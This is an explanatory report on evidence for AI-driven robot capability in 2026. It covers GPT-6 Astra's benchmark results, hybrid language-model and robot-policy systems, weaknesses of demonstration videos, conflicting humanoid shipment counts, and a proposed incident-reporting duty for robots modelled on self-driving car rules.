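The best robot policy on RoboDojo's simulated tasks had an average success rate of 8.80% on 3 July and 19.34% on 10 September. Comparing Astra with the July leaderboard would have shown a lead of almost 14 percentage points instead of three.

The scoring probably did not become easier, because July's leader, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, still had a score of 8.80% in September, though five other policies had passed it. The leaderboard had grown from 30 policies to 40, and the top score in a larger group tends to be higher. But each policy has at least 2,100 trials, so luck alone would not double the top score.

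Most of the gains were on tasks where developers had demonstrations to train on. The best success rate rose from 14.92% to 32.25% on long sequences and from 12.00% to 20.42% on precision tasks. On open instructions, where developers had no demonstrations, it rose only from 1.67% to 4.42%. This pattern is consistent with developers learning how to train for RoboDojo. Some of that may be real progress in learning new tasks, and some may be fitting to the benchmark. RoboDojo's hidden layouts can show whether a policy has memorised the public ones, but not whether it is good at these 42 tasks and little else.

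DM0.5 ranks first because of the memory tasks, on which it succeeded in 47% of trials. The next four policies all succeeded in less than 10%. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would have averaged 12.3%, behind another policy, G0.5, at 16.8%. Much of the rise in the top score could therefore be due to one policy's improvement at remembering what happened earlier in a trial.

Astra's own time at the top was short. By 1 October, Williams was describing it as having been "briefly" the top-rated model.

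### More steps, demonstrations and a partner policy

Other teams soon repeated the RoboDojo test with their own software. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, from the robot company Galbot (2026), found a success rate of 26% on ten of the tasks, with five trials of each. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reported 26.92%. Robot test results rarely agree this closely, and the agreement was possible because anyone can download the simulator. It shows that the result is repeatable in that simulator, but is not evidence that the simulator is realistic.

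*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) then reported a success rate of 81.9% on RoboDojo, with two of the usual conditions changed. Before testing, Astra studied the demonstrations that developers normally use for training and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs for each task. During the test, it could take up to ten times as many movement steps as RoboDojo normally allows.

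The extra steps mattered most on RoboDojo, where they roughly tripled the success rate. That implies a rate of about 27% at the normal limit, even with the notes. About three quarters of the trials unfinished at that limit eventually succeeded. Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried again, but reached the normal limit before it could finish. The largest gains were on precision tasks, so some of Astra's low scores there reflect slow, repeated correction rather than a complete inability to do the task.

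The 81.9% is not comparable with the 76% that human operators achieved under the normal limits. The limits matter because a robot can try to pick up a block many times, but it usually gets only one chance to avoid dropping a glass. When the same team tested Astra on eight kinds of real robot set-up, safety rules and mechanical limits stopped it from relying on extra steps.

The notes helped more on some other benchmarks. On four tasks in SIMPLE, which tests humanoid robots, they raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% at the normal limit. But Zhang and colleagues had tried a simpler method, giving Astra one demonstration from a different layout of the same task, and its success rate on 340 matched trials fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with text. With only one example, the model may copy positions that no longer apply, while a larger set shows what changes between layouts.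 Neither study tested that explanation directly.

Galbot's third change was to combine Astra with the robot policy π0.5. In this hybrid version, π0.5 proposed each movement, and Astra either accepted it or replaced it with a correction. This raised the success rate on the ten RoboDojo tasks from 26% to 48%. π0.5 alone succeeded about 16% of the time on the same mix of tasks. Astra generated or corrected only 14.4% of the movement steps, but this was enough to triple π0.5's success rate.

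Combining Astra with π0.5 did not always improve results. On ten tasks from RoboLab, most of which involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, the hybrid in 46, and π0.5, which had no training on those tasks, in 18. With simulated five-fingered hands, the hybrid had the highest average progress score, 61.6 out of 100, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 and 16.6 for Astra alone.

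The same model's success rate can therefore be anywhere from 22% to 98%, depending on the tasks and the rules. Astra's success rate was even lower, at 11.1%, on LIBERO-GeoMotion, a test designed by Zhou and colleagues in which the instructions are simple but the robot has to turn and move an object along a precise path.

### Comparing language models with each other

By late October, several companies had models that could control robots. The simulated benchmark RoboColiseum (a different project from RoboColosseum) compared four of them using the same control software. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) dates the report to 20 October. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and Astra scored 75.99%. The 0.29-point gap is too small to treat as a real difference without evidence that repeated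 runs vary by less.

The language models were far better than robot-specific policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse than one such policy, Paimon, at general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. It lifted the pot with both hands once the testers told it to hold the handles.

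The testers also removed parts of the control software to see what the model relied on. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of earlier moves, the model solved two of four block-placing layouts instead of all four. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same failed placement. A score for "GPT-6 Astra" therefore depends partly on the software around it, as with the hybrid systems.

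The testing firm Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics, a test with physical robot arms, in October. In November it followed with AA-Robotics-Sim, which it describes in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. The model gets five practice trials per task and may keep the notes and code it writes. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

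GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first with a progress score of 71.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 trials. Claude Fable 5.2 was second, with a score of 57.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol was third, with 53.7. GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect results at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor.

The dishwasher was much harder. In 90 trials across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The score of 71.0 is an average over ten tasks, so good results at music and arithmetic can hide near-total failure at the chores people would most like to hand over.

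### Results on real robots

The most useful real-robot comparison is between two versions of Astra. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes Ember-0, a test from the robot infrastructure company XDOF. The test has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, including tool use, careful gripping and handling cloth. XDOF ran each task 30 times on six identical stations, which can complete all 480 trials in a day. The average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later.

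With 480 trials each, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gain of 21.6 points. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid trials. XDOF expects models to reach the top of the test's range soon, after which the test would no longer measure progress.

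In smaller tests, too, language models handled simple tasks but often failed at precise ones. In the real-robot trials by Zhou, Hou and colleagues, Astra had an overall success rate of 40%. It picked and placed objects reliably but failed completely at some tasks that needed exact movements. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test by the data company Toloka in which Astra controlled a two-armed robot directly. Astra succeeded in 90% of the harder object-selection trials, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier test. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

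These success rates cannot be compared with RoboDojo's because the robots and tasks differ. Together, though, they show that Astra's ability was not limited to simulation. The Ember-0 results also show that this ability was still improving quickly in November. By then, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models held the top two places in the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

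### Speed and cost

Galbot timed Astra's decisions in a simulated walking test, pausing the simulation for each one. Thirty seconds of simulated movement took 250 decisions averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two hours and 46 minutes in total. None of the five attempts reached the goal. 机器之心 reports that an attempt to have Astra steer a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up.

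Costs are also high. Galbot's 50 direct trials on RoboDojo used 1.132 billion tokens (the small pieces of text and image data that developers pay for), or about 23 million per trial. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* estimates that a million tokens cost roughly a dollar in this kind of work, because most are repeated input billed at a discount. At that rate, one attempt at a tabletop task costs about $23, or about $12 with π0.5 as a partner. Toloka paid about $5 per trial on its real robot.

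A language model that makes decisions slowly can still produce fast movements by writing a program to control the robot. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write code for two simulated hands on a piano, which sent 45 numbers to the joints 20 times a second. After 33 attempts, its two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.902 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.886 for a policy trained through trial and error (reinforcement learning). A Chopin excerpt reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. A program of this kind suits a melody known in advance, but not tasks that require reacting to unexpected events, such as a cup starting to slip.

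### Signs before September

Researchers had published signs of progress before Astra. In June 2026, Anthropic released the second phase of Project Fetch, in which its Claude models program a four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each task three times, and Anthropic judged it "quite reliable" on the tasks within its range. The company stressed that the progress had not come from a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a system of AI agents that wrote robot programs from basic commands and matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

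The clearest warning came on 9 July in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on kitchen tasks by having them directly control a simulated arm. Newer models were better at reaching the right object, touching it and gripping it, but they still completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks. The researchers expected future models to do better but did not predict how soon.

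Steady progress on individual steps can produce a sudden rise in completed tasks. If a task has five steps and the robot has the same chance $q$ of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is $q^5$. When $q$ is 50%, the robot succeeds in about 3% of trials. When $q$ rises by half, to 75%, it succeeds in about 24%, nearly eight times as often. This assumes that the robot cannot recover from a failed step. Astra can try again, which would raise its success rate further.

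RoboDojo's own progress score would have given less warning. GPT-5.5 scored 1.13 out of 100, hardly more than its 0.88% success rate, so its failed attempts earned almost no partial credit. Berman and colleagues saw progress earlier because they recorded smaller achievements, such as touching the object.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came with Astra. Zhang and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5 but did not test the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI used for comparison in its launch post. If Sol could already complete 10% of the RoboDojo tasks, the ability grew over two releases and people noticed only at the second. Running Sol through the same 2,100 trials would answer this, as long as OpenAI keeps the old model available.

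### Whether language models will replace robot policies

Williams quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could become good at both reasoning and movement. But Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot. A robot would still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

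The main argument for replacement is the rate of improvement. Success on Ember-0 doubled in about two months, and the gains included tasks with cloth and knots, which need more than picking and placing. A language model can also attempt a new task without recorded demonstrations, which a robot policy usually needs.

Speed is the harder obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a four-legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second. The language models they tested made between 0.2 and 0.4, even without extended reasoning, so they would have to become a few hundred times faster. The gap matters much less for a fixed arm that moves objects on a table, because the arm can pause between decisions without falling over. So replacement could come early in laboratories and light manufacturing, and much later for robots that walk or work around people.

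For now, combining a language model with a robot policy looks like the better choice for difficult tasks. The hybrid of Astra and π0.5 beat either one alone on RoboDojo and at handling objects with five-fingered hands. It kept fast, practised movements and added a model that could notice mistakes. But the RoboLab result shows that a weak robot policy can reduce performance, so the case for a hybrid depends on robot policies continuing to improve too. Language models may also help improve them. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulations and produce training data, which would be useful even if Astra never controlled a robot outside a laboratory.

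Part of the disagreement is about whether Astra learned from robot data. Testers did not fine-tune it, but its original training may still have included such data. In its launch post, OpenAI credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and does not mention robot recordings. The company employs roboticists and, according to 机器之心, plans to build humanoid robots, so it would have had reasons to include robot data.

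Some indirect evidence suggests that general training is enough. Anthropic reported gains without a deliberate robotics effort, although for an earlier model than the one that matched Astra on RoboColiseum. Astra's success with upside-down images is also hard to explain as imitation of stored robot recordings. Robot data could still have helped, and if so, later gains may depend on how much more of it developers can collect. Otherwise, any new general-purpose model could bring another jump in robot control, even one from a company with no interest in robots.

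## Evidence from demonstrations, pilots and robots in use

For many physical tasks, including cooking and taking out the trash, most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the robots. They publish videos, run pilots with customers and announce how many robots they have sold. This evidence covers jobs that laboratories seldom test, and a robot that does paid work in a warehouse has succeeded under conditions its maker did not set. But companies decide what to release, and they have a reason to leave out failures. Shimel (2026), in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, suggests judging humanoid robots by whether customers keep paying for useful work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain", but very little of the public evidence can be used to check this.

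### What a company video leaves out

A video of a robot putting a cup in a dishwasher proves that the robot did it once. It seldom shows how many attempts came before. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ and its makers film $n$ attempts, the chance of getting at least one good take is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A clip of that success could look exactly like one from a robot that never fails.

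Most robot videos are short and heavily edited. A long, uncut video is better evidence of how reliable a robot is. If a robot mishandles one package in 20, a clip of ten packages has a 60% chance of showing no mistakes, but a clip of 100 has less than a 1% chance. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore gives some weight to an uncut, hour-long video from the company Figure, in which a humanoid sorted packages with about 95% accuracy.

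Some demonstration videos are also sped up. Epoch AI found bedroom-tidying videos that ran at up to ten times real speed. The speed-up varies in a Skild AI clip of a robot putting earphones in their case, so viewers can only guess how long the task took.

A person out of view may also be controlling the robot. 1X's humanoid Neo has watered plants on video, but Epoch AI thinks the robot was probably not acting autonomously. Teleoperation shows what the hardware can do but gives no information about the policy.

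Even a robot that works alone may have practised on the object in the video. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. Epoch AI suspects the company had trained it on those particular locks, because it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. People may also have done the hard parts of the task. In one cooking demonstration, they had already peeled and cut the ingredients. In a furniture demonstration from Berkeley, a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

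A careful viewer can check for most of these omissions.

| Question | Good evidence | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| How many times did the robot try? | A count of all attempts, including failures | Assume the clip shows one of the best |
| Is the recording continuous? | One uncut take with a clock in view | Assume there were failures between the cuts |
| How fast did the robot work? | A stated playback speed, or a person moving in the same shot | Do not estimate the speed |
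| Who chose the movements? | A clear statement that nobody controlled or helped the robot | Treat the clip as evidence about the hardware only |
| Had the robot trained on these objects or in this room? | A description of the training data, or objects brought by an outsider | Assume it had |
| What did people do before and after? | Footage of the setup and the reset | Credit only the steps on screen |
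| Has anyone else seen it work? | A customer or tester who picked the task on the day | Wait for a second source |

A video can still be important evidence when no robot has done the task before, because one unfaked success shows that the task is possible. The first public signs of GPT-6 Astra's ability were videos of this kind. But such a video cannot show how often the robot would succeed on another day in a different kitchen.

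### The World Humanoid Robot Games

Contests remove some of these doubts, because the organisers choose the tasks and judges watch the robots live. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, drew 666 teams and 2,056 robots. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (闫, 2026) reports that 21 of the 51 events imitated work in places such as factories, hotels and homes. In the hotel event, teams had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock a guest room and make beds. Judges scored robots on the number of tasks completed, collisions and smoothness of movement. In the restaurant event, a robot lost points if it set a microwave timer more than a minute off.

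The workplace events allowed remote control, so readers can judge how capable a robot's policy was from a published score only if the control method is reported with it. The organisers multiplied a team's score by 1 if its robot was fully autonomous and by 0.5 if a person controlled it. A remotely controlled robot that did everything perfectly would therefore tie with an autonomous one that earned half the points.

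A 30-minute session at the Games is too short to establish commercial viability, although Liu Weiliang, a Beijing city official, said that performance there was itself evidence of it. A robot that breaks down once every ten hours on average would complete about 95% of such sessions without breaking down, yet it would break down more than twice a day in a hotel that ran it around the clock. Teams could also prepare for events they knew about in advance.

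The athletic results are even less informative about useful work. The robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out that a track is predictable, while a shirt changes shape whenever someone picks up a corner. Fung would rather know whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object, notice and correct its own mistakes, and work for a long time without human intervention.

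### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence for 14 tasks and judged how close robots were to doing each one commercially. It chose tasks that mattered economically, used skills that might carry over to other work, and had enough demonstrations to judge. For each task, it assessed the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost and transfer. It considered only robots that acted without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they follow fixed routines.

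The review sorts robots' progress on a task into five stages. At the first, early research, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At the second, "significant limits", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At the third, lab validation, they do the task reasonably reliably in controlled conditions. The fourth is pilots, which are real but limited deployments. At the fifth, production, robots do the job commercially with proven economic value.

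| Task | Stage | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Positioned planks of one type | Tools, screws and varied parts |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat, made a sandwich | Whole recipes, and learning new ones |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Plugged four types of rigid connector into open ports | Flexible cables in a cramped case |
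| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Used keys, put earphones in a case, laced shoes | New locks, cases and shoes |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Poured from a watering can | Spills, water on leaves, new plants |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded and started a dishwasher | Cutlery, and the job as a whole |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag out of a building | Removing the bag from the bin and closing it |
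| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | One uncut hour at about 95% accuracy | About four times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts | 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Tidied and made beds in new homes | Often failed on the first try |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs at Narita Airport | No robot did every part of the task |
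| Deliver food | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones served paying customers | Small service areas |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm, Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Vulcan works away from people; staff must position Stretch |
| Maneuver underwater | Production | Commercial inspection vehicles | About two hours of battery life |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot, compared with only one of the 11 others. Epoch AI attributes this gap to two things that also make navigation easier to simulate: small positioning errors rarely matter, and there is little contact to manage.

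The review treats slow movement as a smaller obstacle than transfer, the ability to handle new objects and settings without retraining. A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. Few companies had demonstrated transfer. A warehouse can arrange its shelves to suit a robot, but people would not want to retrain a household robot every time they bought new pans.

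Two of the review's figures show how much the choice of task matters. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged a success rate of about 52% on a set of "Olympic" tasks that included using a key. The difference is weak evidence about which company has the better policy, because napkins are all alike and a badly folded one does little harm, while a key has to enter the lock at the right angle. Physical Intelligence had also collected less than nine hours of training data for most of its Olympic tasks.

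The same pattern appears within single companies. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70% of trials from an easy starting position but only 40% from a messy one, although the messy version had more demonstrations (3,000 versus 2,000). DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten paying commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. This is much stronger evidence than a video, but it covers only simple, uniform items.

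Epoch AI's stages are judgements, and some rest on thin data. Its figure for the reliability of warehouse robots, over 99% and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists. It inferred high reliability for underwater vehicles from customers' continued use of them over years. That is reasonable, but customers may also keep using a robot that fails often if the alternative is sending down a diver. The review also takes the best robot for each task, and no robot on sale has all of these abilities.

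The review also predates autumn 2026. It predicted that general-purpose language models would help robots plan and track progress, not control their arms directly. GPT-6 Astra, which needs no demonstrations, mainly casts doubt on the review's conclusion about transfer. The newer results give less reason to change the stages for housework, because language models still failed at nearly all the simulated dishwasher and laundry tasks.

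### How many humanoids have makers shipped?

Progress is hard to measure by sales as well as by skill, because the published sales counts differ by a factor of two. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. The market research firm Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 worldwide in the first three quarters, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). China cannot have shipped more robots in six months than the whole world did in nine, so at least one count is wrong or they measure different things.

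The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, an industry body, released the larger number at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August. The news reports do not explain how the committee counted. On the same day, Counterpoint Research (2026) published a first-half figure of 22,000, along with shipment figures for the five largest makers.

Other organisations also counted shipments over the same six months. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's estimate, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a count from a second Chinese industry group.

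| Publisher | Robots counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers only | Over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | China only | Over 40,000 |

Production figures from the two largest makers closely match Counterpoint's figures. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Unitree had built about 11,000 two-legged humanoids by early June and that AgiBot finished its 15,000th robot in late June, for a combined total of about 26,000 since each company began. Each company shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (cited in Fortune, 2026). That leaves fewer than 16,000 for the first half of 2026, plus whatever Unitree built in the rest of June. Counterpoint's figures for the two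 companies are 9,700 and just over 7,000, or about 16,700 together.

The committee's total is much harder to reconcile with these numbers. If AgiBot and Unitree shipped 16,700 robots, it implies that other Chinese makers shipped more than 23,000, while Counterpoint's total leaves only about 5,300 for all other makers worldwide.

A broader definition of "humanoid" could explain the gap. The term may or may not include wheeled robots, half-size classroom robots or home companions. Counting orders as shipments would also raise the total. *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？* (杭, 2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH had more than 13,361 orders for its U1 by 30 June, while Counterpoint credits UBTECH with only about a thousand deliveries in the first half. Those orders alone would account for almost three quarters of the gap, although there is no evidence that the committee included them.

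Official Chinese forecasts are also about twice as high as Counterpoint's. An official at China's industry ministry expected the country to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, while Counterpoint expected world shipments of just over 50,000. The consistent ratio of about two suggests a difference in definitions rather than an arithmetic mistake. Counterpoint's figures are better for counting the robots that customers have received, because they agree with the makers' own production totals.

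Two articles using the same IDC count can seem to disagree about China's share of humanoid robots. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives the share bought by customers in China, while Koetsier's article gives the share made by Chinese companies, which is 95%.

### What the robots do after delivery

Even a correct sales figure would be weak evidence of what robots can do. Counterpoint attributed more than 60% of first-half shipments to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing made up 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. IDC found that about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres. A robot rented out to dance needs balance but little manipulation. A person usually controls a robot that collects training data, so its sale is evidence that customers want better control policies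 than they have.

TechNode (2026) reports an estimate from Smart Analytics Global that seems to contradict this, in which industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The estimates could both be right if "commercial" includes paid performances, but a reader who saw only one could misunderstand what the robots were doing.

Humanoids are also a small part of robotics. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025 and 556,000 industrial robots. Amazon alone has more than a million robots, though most have little autonomy. A count of humanoids would miss Vulcan, the robotic arm that performs one of Epoch AI's two production-stage tasks.

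Work records would be more useful than sales records. The most important measures are how long robots work, how often people have to help them, how fast they are, and how much training each new job requires. Companies occasionally release such figures, usually in interviews, but have no common definitions for them.

Help from people can cancel out the labour that a robot saves. If a robot needs help every 30 minutes and each problem takes three minutes to fix, one person can look after about ten robots, or fewer if several need help at the same time. If each robot needs help every six minutes, one person can look after only two. Loki Robotics reports that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but many unusual situations required teleoperation. Without knowing the number and length of those interventions, nobody can calculate how much work the robots saved.

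A short record without interventions leaves a lot of uncertainty. If interventions happen at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that fits the record at 95% confidence satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

DYNA's 24 hours without help are therefore compatible with a robot that needs help once every eight hours on average. To show that a robot needs help less than once a week, a company would have to run it continuously for about three weeks without helping it.

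刘 (2026), in *人形机器人进入生产力验证期，离ChatGPT时刻还有多远？*, reports several of these measures for Galaxea, the company that built a robot that picks and packs goods for the retailer JD.com. On a stand at the World Robot Conference, the robot filled more than 100 orders in a day without human help. By the same kind of calculation, it could still need help with about one order in 34. Galaxea had also prepared the stand, so the result is closer to a long live demonstration than to a record from a working warehouse.

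Galaxea's founder, Gao Jiyang, said that robots worked at about 70 to 80% of human speed and that a new multi-step job took roughly ten hours of further training. He hoped to reduce this to one hour in 2027. Training time per job is a good measure of transfer, because a robot that can apply what it has already learned needs less training for a new job. But ten hours could mean ten hours of recordings or ten hours of computing, which have very different costs. The figure is also hard to interpret without a target success rate, because training to 99% takes longer than training to 80%.

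Other makers were less optimistic. According to MERICS, UBTECH's founder said humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. Unitree has worked with car factories since 2024 but has not deployed its robots there widely. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, told Liu that the robots were too slow and often needed retraining for each new task. He added that success rates can approach 100% in a fixed, well-practised setting but drop sharply when the objects or surroundings change. These admissions deserve more weight than the optimistic claims because a company that sells robots has little to gain from them.

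Hardware failures need to be recorded separately. Zhang Yufeng, the head of the robot company 无界动力, told 韦 (2026), in *机器人运动会探营｜从表演到干活，人形机器人这一年跑通了哪些环节*, that mature industrial arms reach tens of thousands of hours on the main measures of failure. For newer AI-driven robots, thousands of hours is a good result, and there is no international standard for measuring this. If each robot fails every 1,000 hours on average, a warehouse running 100 of them continuously would average one breakdown every ten hours, compared with one every 12 or 13 days if each robot fails every 30,000 hours.

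Even the number of workplaces that use robots can be misleading. In June 2026, Chinese authorities started a programme under which each province must select at least 20 sites for real-world robot training, and each centrally owned state company must select at least ten uses. The programme may produce good data, but some employers will use robots because the government told them to. Repeat orders that employers pay for with their own money would be better evidence of value.

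### What self-driving companies have to report

Self-driving cars are the one kind of general-purpose robot with years of compulsory reporting. In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system, or an advanced driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was in use within the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window stops companies from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back at the last moment. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report minor ones monthly.

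NHTSA publishes much of this data, but it warns against using the raw totals to compare companies. The reports do not include the number of miles driven, so a company with 1,000 cars may have more crashes than one with ten even if its cars are safer. Companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. A company whose cars send it data after every impact will report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

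California has required companies testing self-driving vehicles to report their miles and every disengagement each year. A disengagement happens when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over. Newspapers have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

The disengagement rate for self-driving cars is easy to distort because companies decide which takeovers were needed for safety. In Apple's report for 2018, the broad count showed a disengagement about every 1.1 miles. Apple then began to count only "important" disengagements and found 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles, a difference due mostly to the narrower definition.

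A company can also improve its score without improving its cars, by driving on empty roads or telling its test drivers to wait longer before they take over. The reports cover testing, so they leave out much of the driving a company does once it has permission to run a commercial service. In 2025, California proposed replacing them with more specific reports of events such as system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and cannot continue.

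Comparisons of injuries avoid many of these problems. A 2024 study by Waymo researchers covered the company's first 7.14 million miles without a driver. Its cars were involved in about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas, or about four crashes instead of the 20 expected at the human rate. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, so few crashes would occur by chance in only about two of every 100,000 such studies.

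Rarer outcomes take more driving to measure. A 2025 update covered 56.7 million miles, enough to report 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. The researchers worked for Waymo, and Waymo chose where its cars drove. People also fail to report many minor crashes, so the human rate has to be adjusted. Still, outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the reports it must file with NHTSA, which makes the comparison much easier to trust than a company's unsupported claim.

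### A reporting duty for other robots

A similar rule for other robots would have to require records of both failures and the amount of work done, because either one alone can mislead, as the example of cars shows.

| What a company would record | Nearest equivalent for cars | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked and tasks completed, by type of job | Miles driven | How much work the failures should be compared with |
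| Each intervention, with its cause and length | Disengagements | How much human labour the robot still needs |
| Hours under teleoperation | None in the crash reports | How much of the work the policy did itself |
| Injuries, collisions with people and serious damage | Crash reports | How much harm the robot causes |
| Policy version and robot model | Software and hardware version | Whether an update changed performance |
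| Data and setup time for each new job | None | How well the policy transfers |

The definition of an intervention should not depend on whether the company thinks it was necessary. A rule could count every time a person touches the robot, sends it a movement command or restarts it during a job. Companies could then add a reason for each one. The count would be higher than most companies would like, but readers would be able to see when a company had recounted its interventions as Apple did.

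Car companies have raised several objections that robot makers could repeat, including the need for secrecy. In a 2025 court case over access to NHTSA's data, Tesla argued that details such as software versions would help its competitors. Similar details could reveal which of a robot maker's updates had worked. A regulator could collect the full records and publish them later, or publish only totals for each type of job.

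Companies also say the figures invite unfair comparisons. Waymo and its former rival Cruise criticised rankings based on disengagements, because a company that tests on difficult streets looks worse than one that avoids them. The objection is stronger for other robots, because their work varies more than driving does. An hour of folding napkins, for example, has little in common with an hour of cleaning a kitchen. Reporting by type of job would help, although someone would have to define the types and keep them stable as robots took on new work.

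The cost of reporting is a more serious objection for small companies. A maker with 20 robots in pilots may not have staff to file reports, so a rule could exempt it until its fleet reached a certain size. Larger makers already need logs of faults and interventions to improve their policies, so most of the extra work would be agreeing on definitions and checking the entries.

A detailed record of a household robot's failures could invade a family's privacy by revealing when people are at home or what they own. The figures in the table can be reported without pictures or addresses, but regulators might need camera footage to investigate an injury. The family would have a fair claim to decide who sees that footage.

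The case for mandatory reporting is also stronger for a driverless car, which can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to be near it, than for an arm that folds towels in a closed room. US employers already have to report work-related deaths and serious injuries to the workplace safety agency. Those reports would capture the worst accidents with factory robots, but not how many hours the robots worked, how often people intervened or which version of the control policy was running. A reasonable first step would be to require full reports for robots that move among the public and leave fenced-off machines under the existing rules. The public would then learn about delivery robots and humanoids in shops, but most of the evidence about warehouses would still depend on what companies chose to publish.

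## How a monitor could detect a rapid advance

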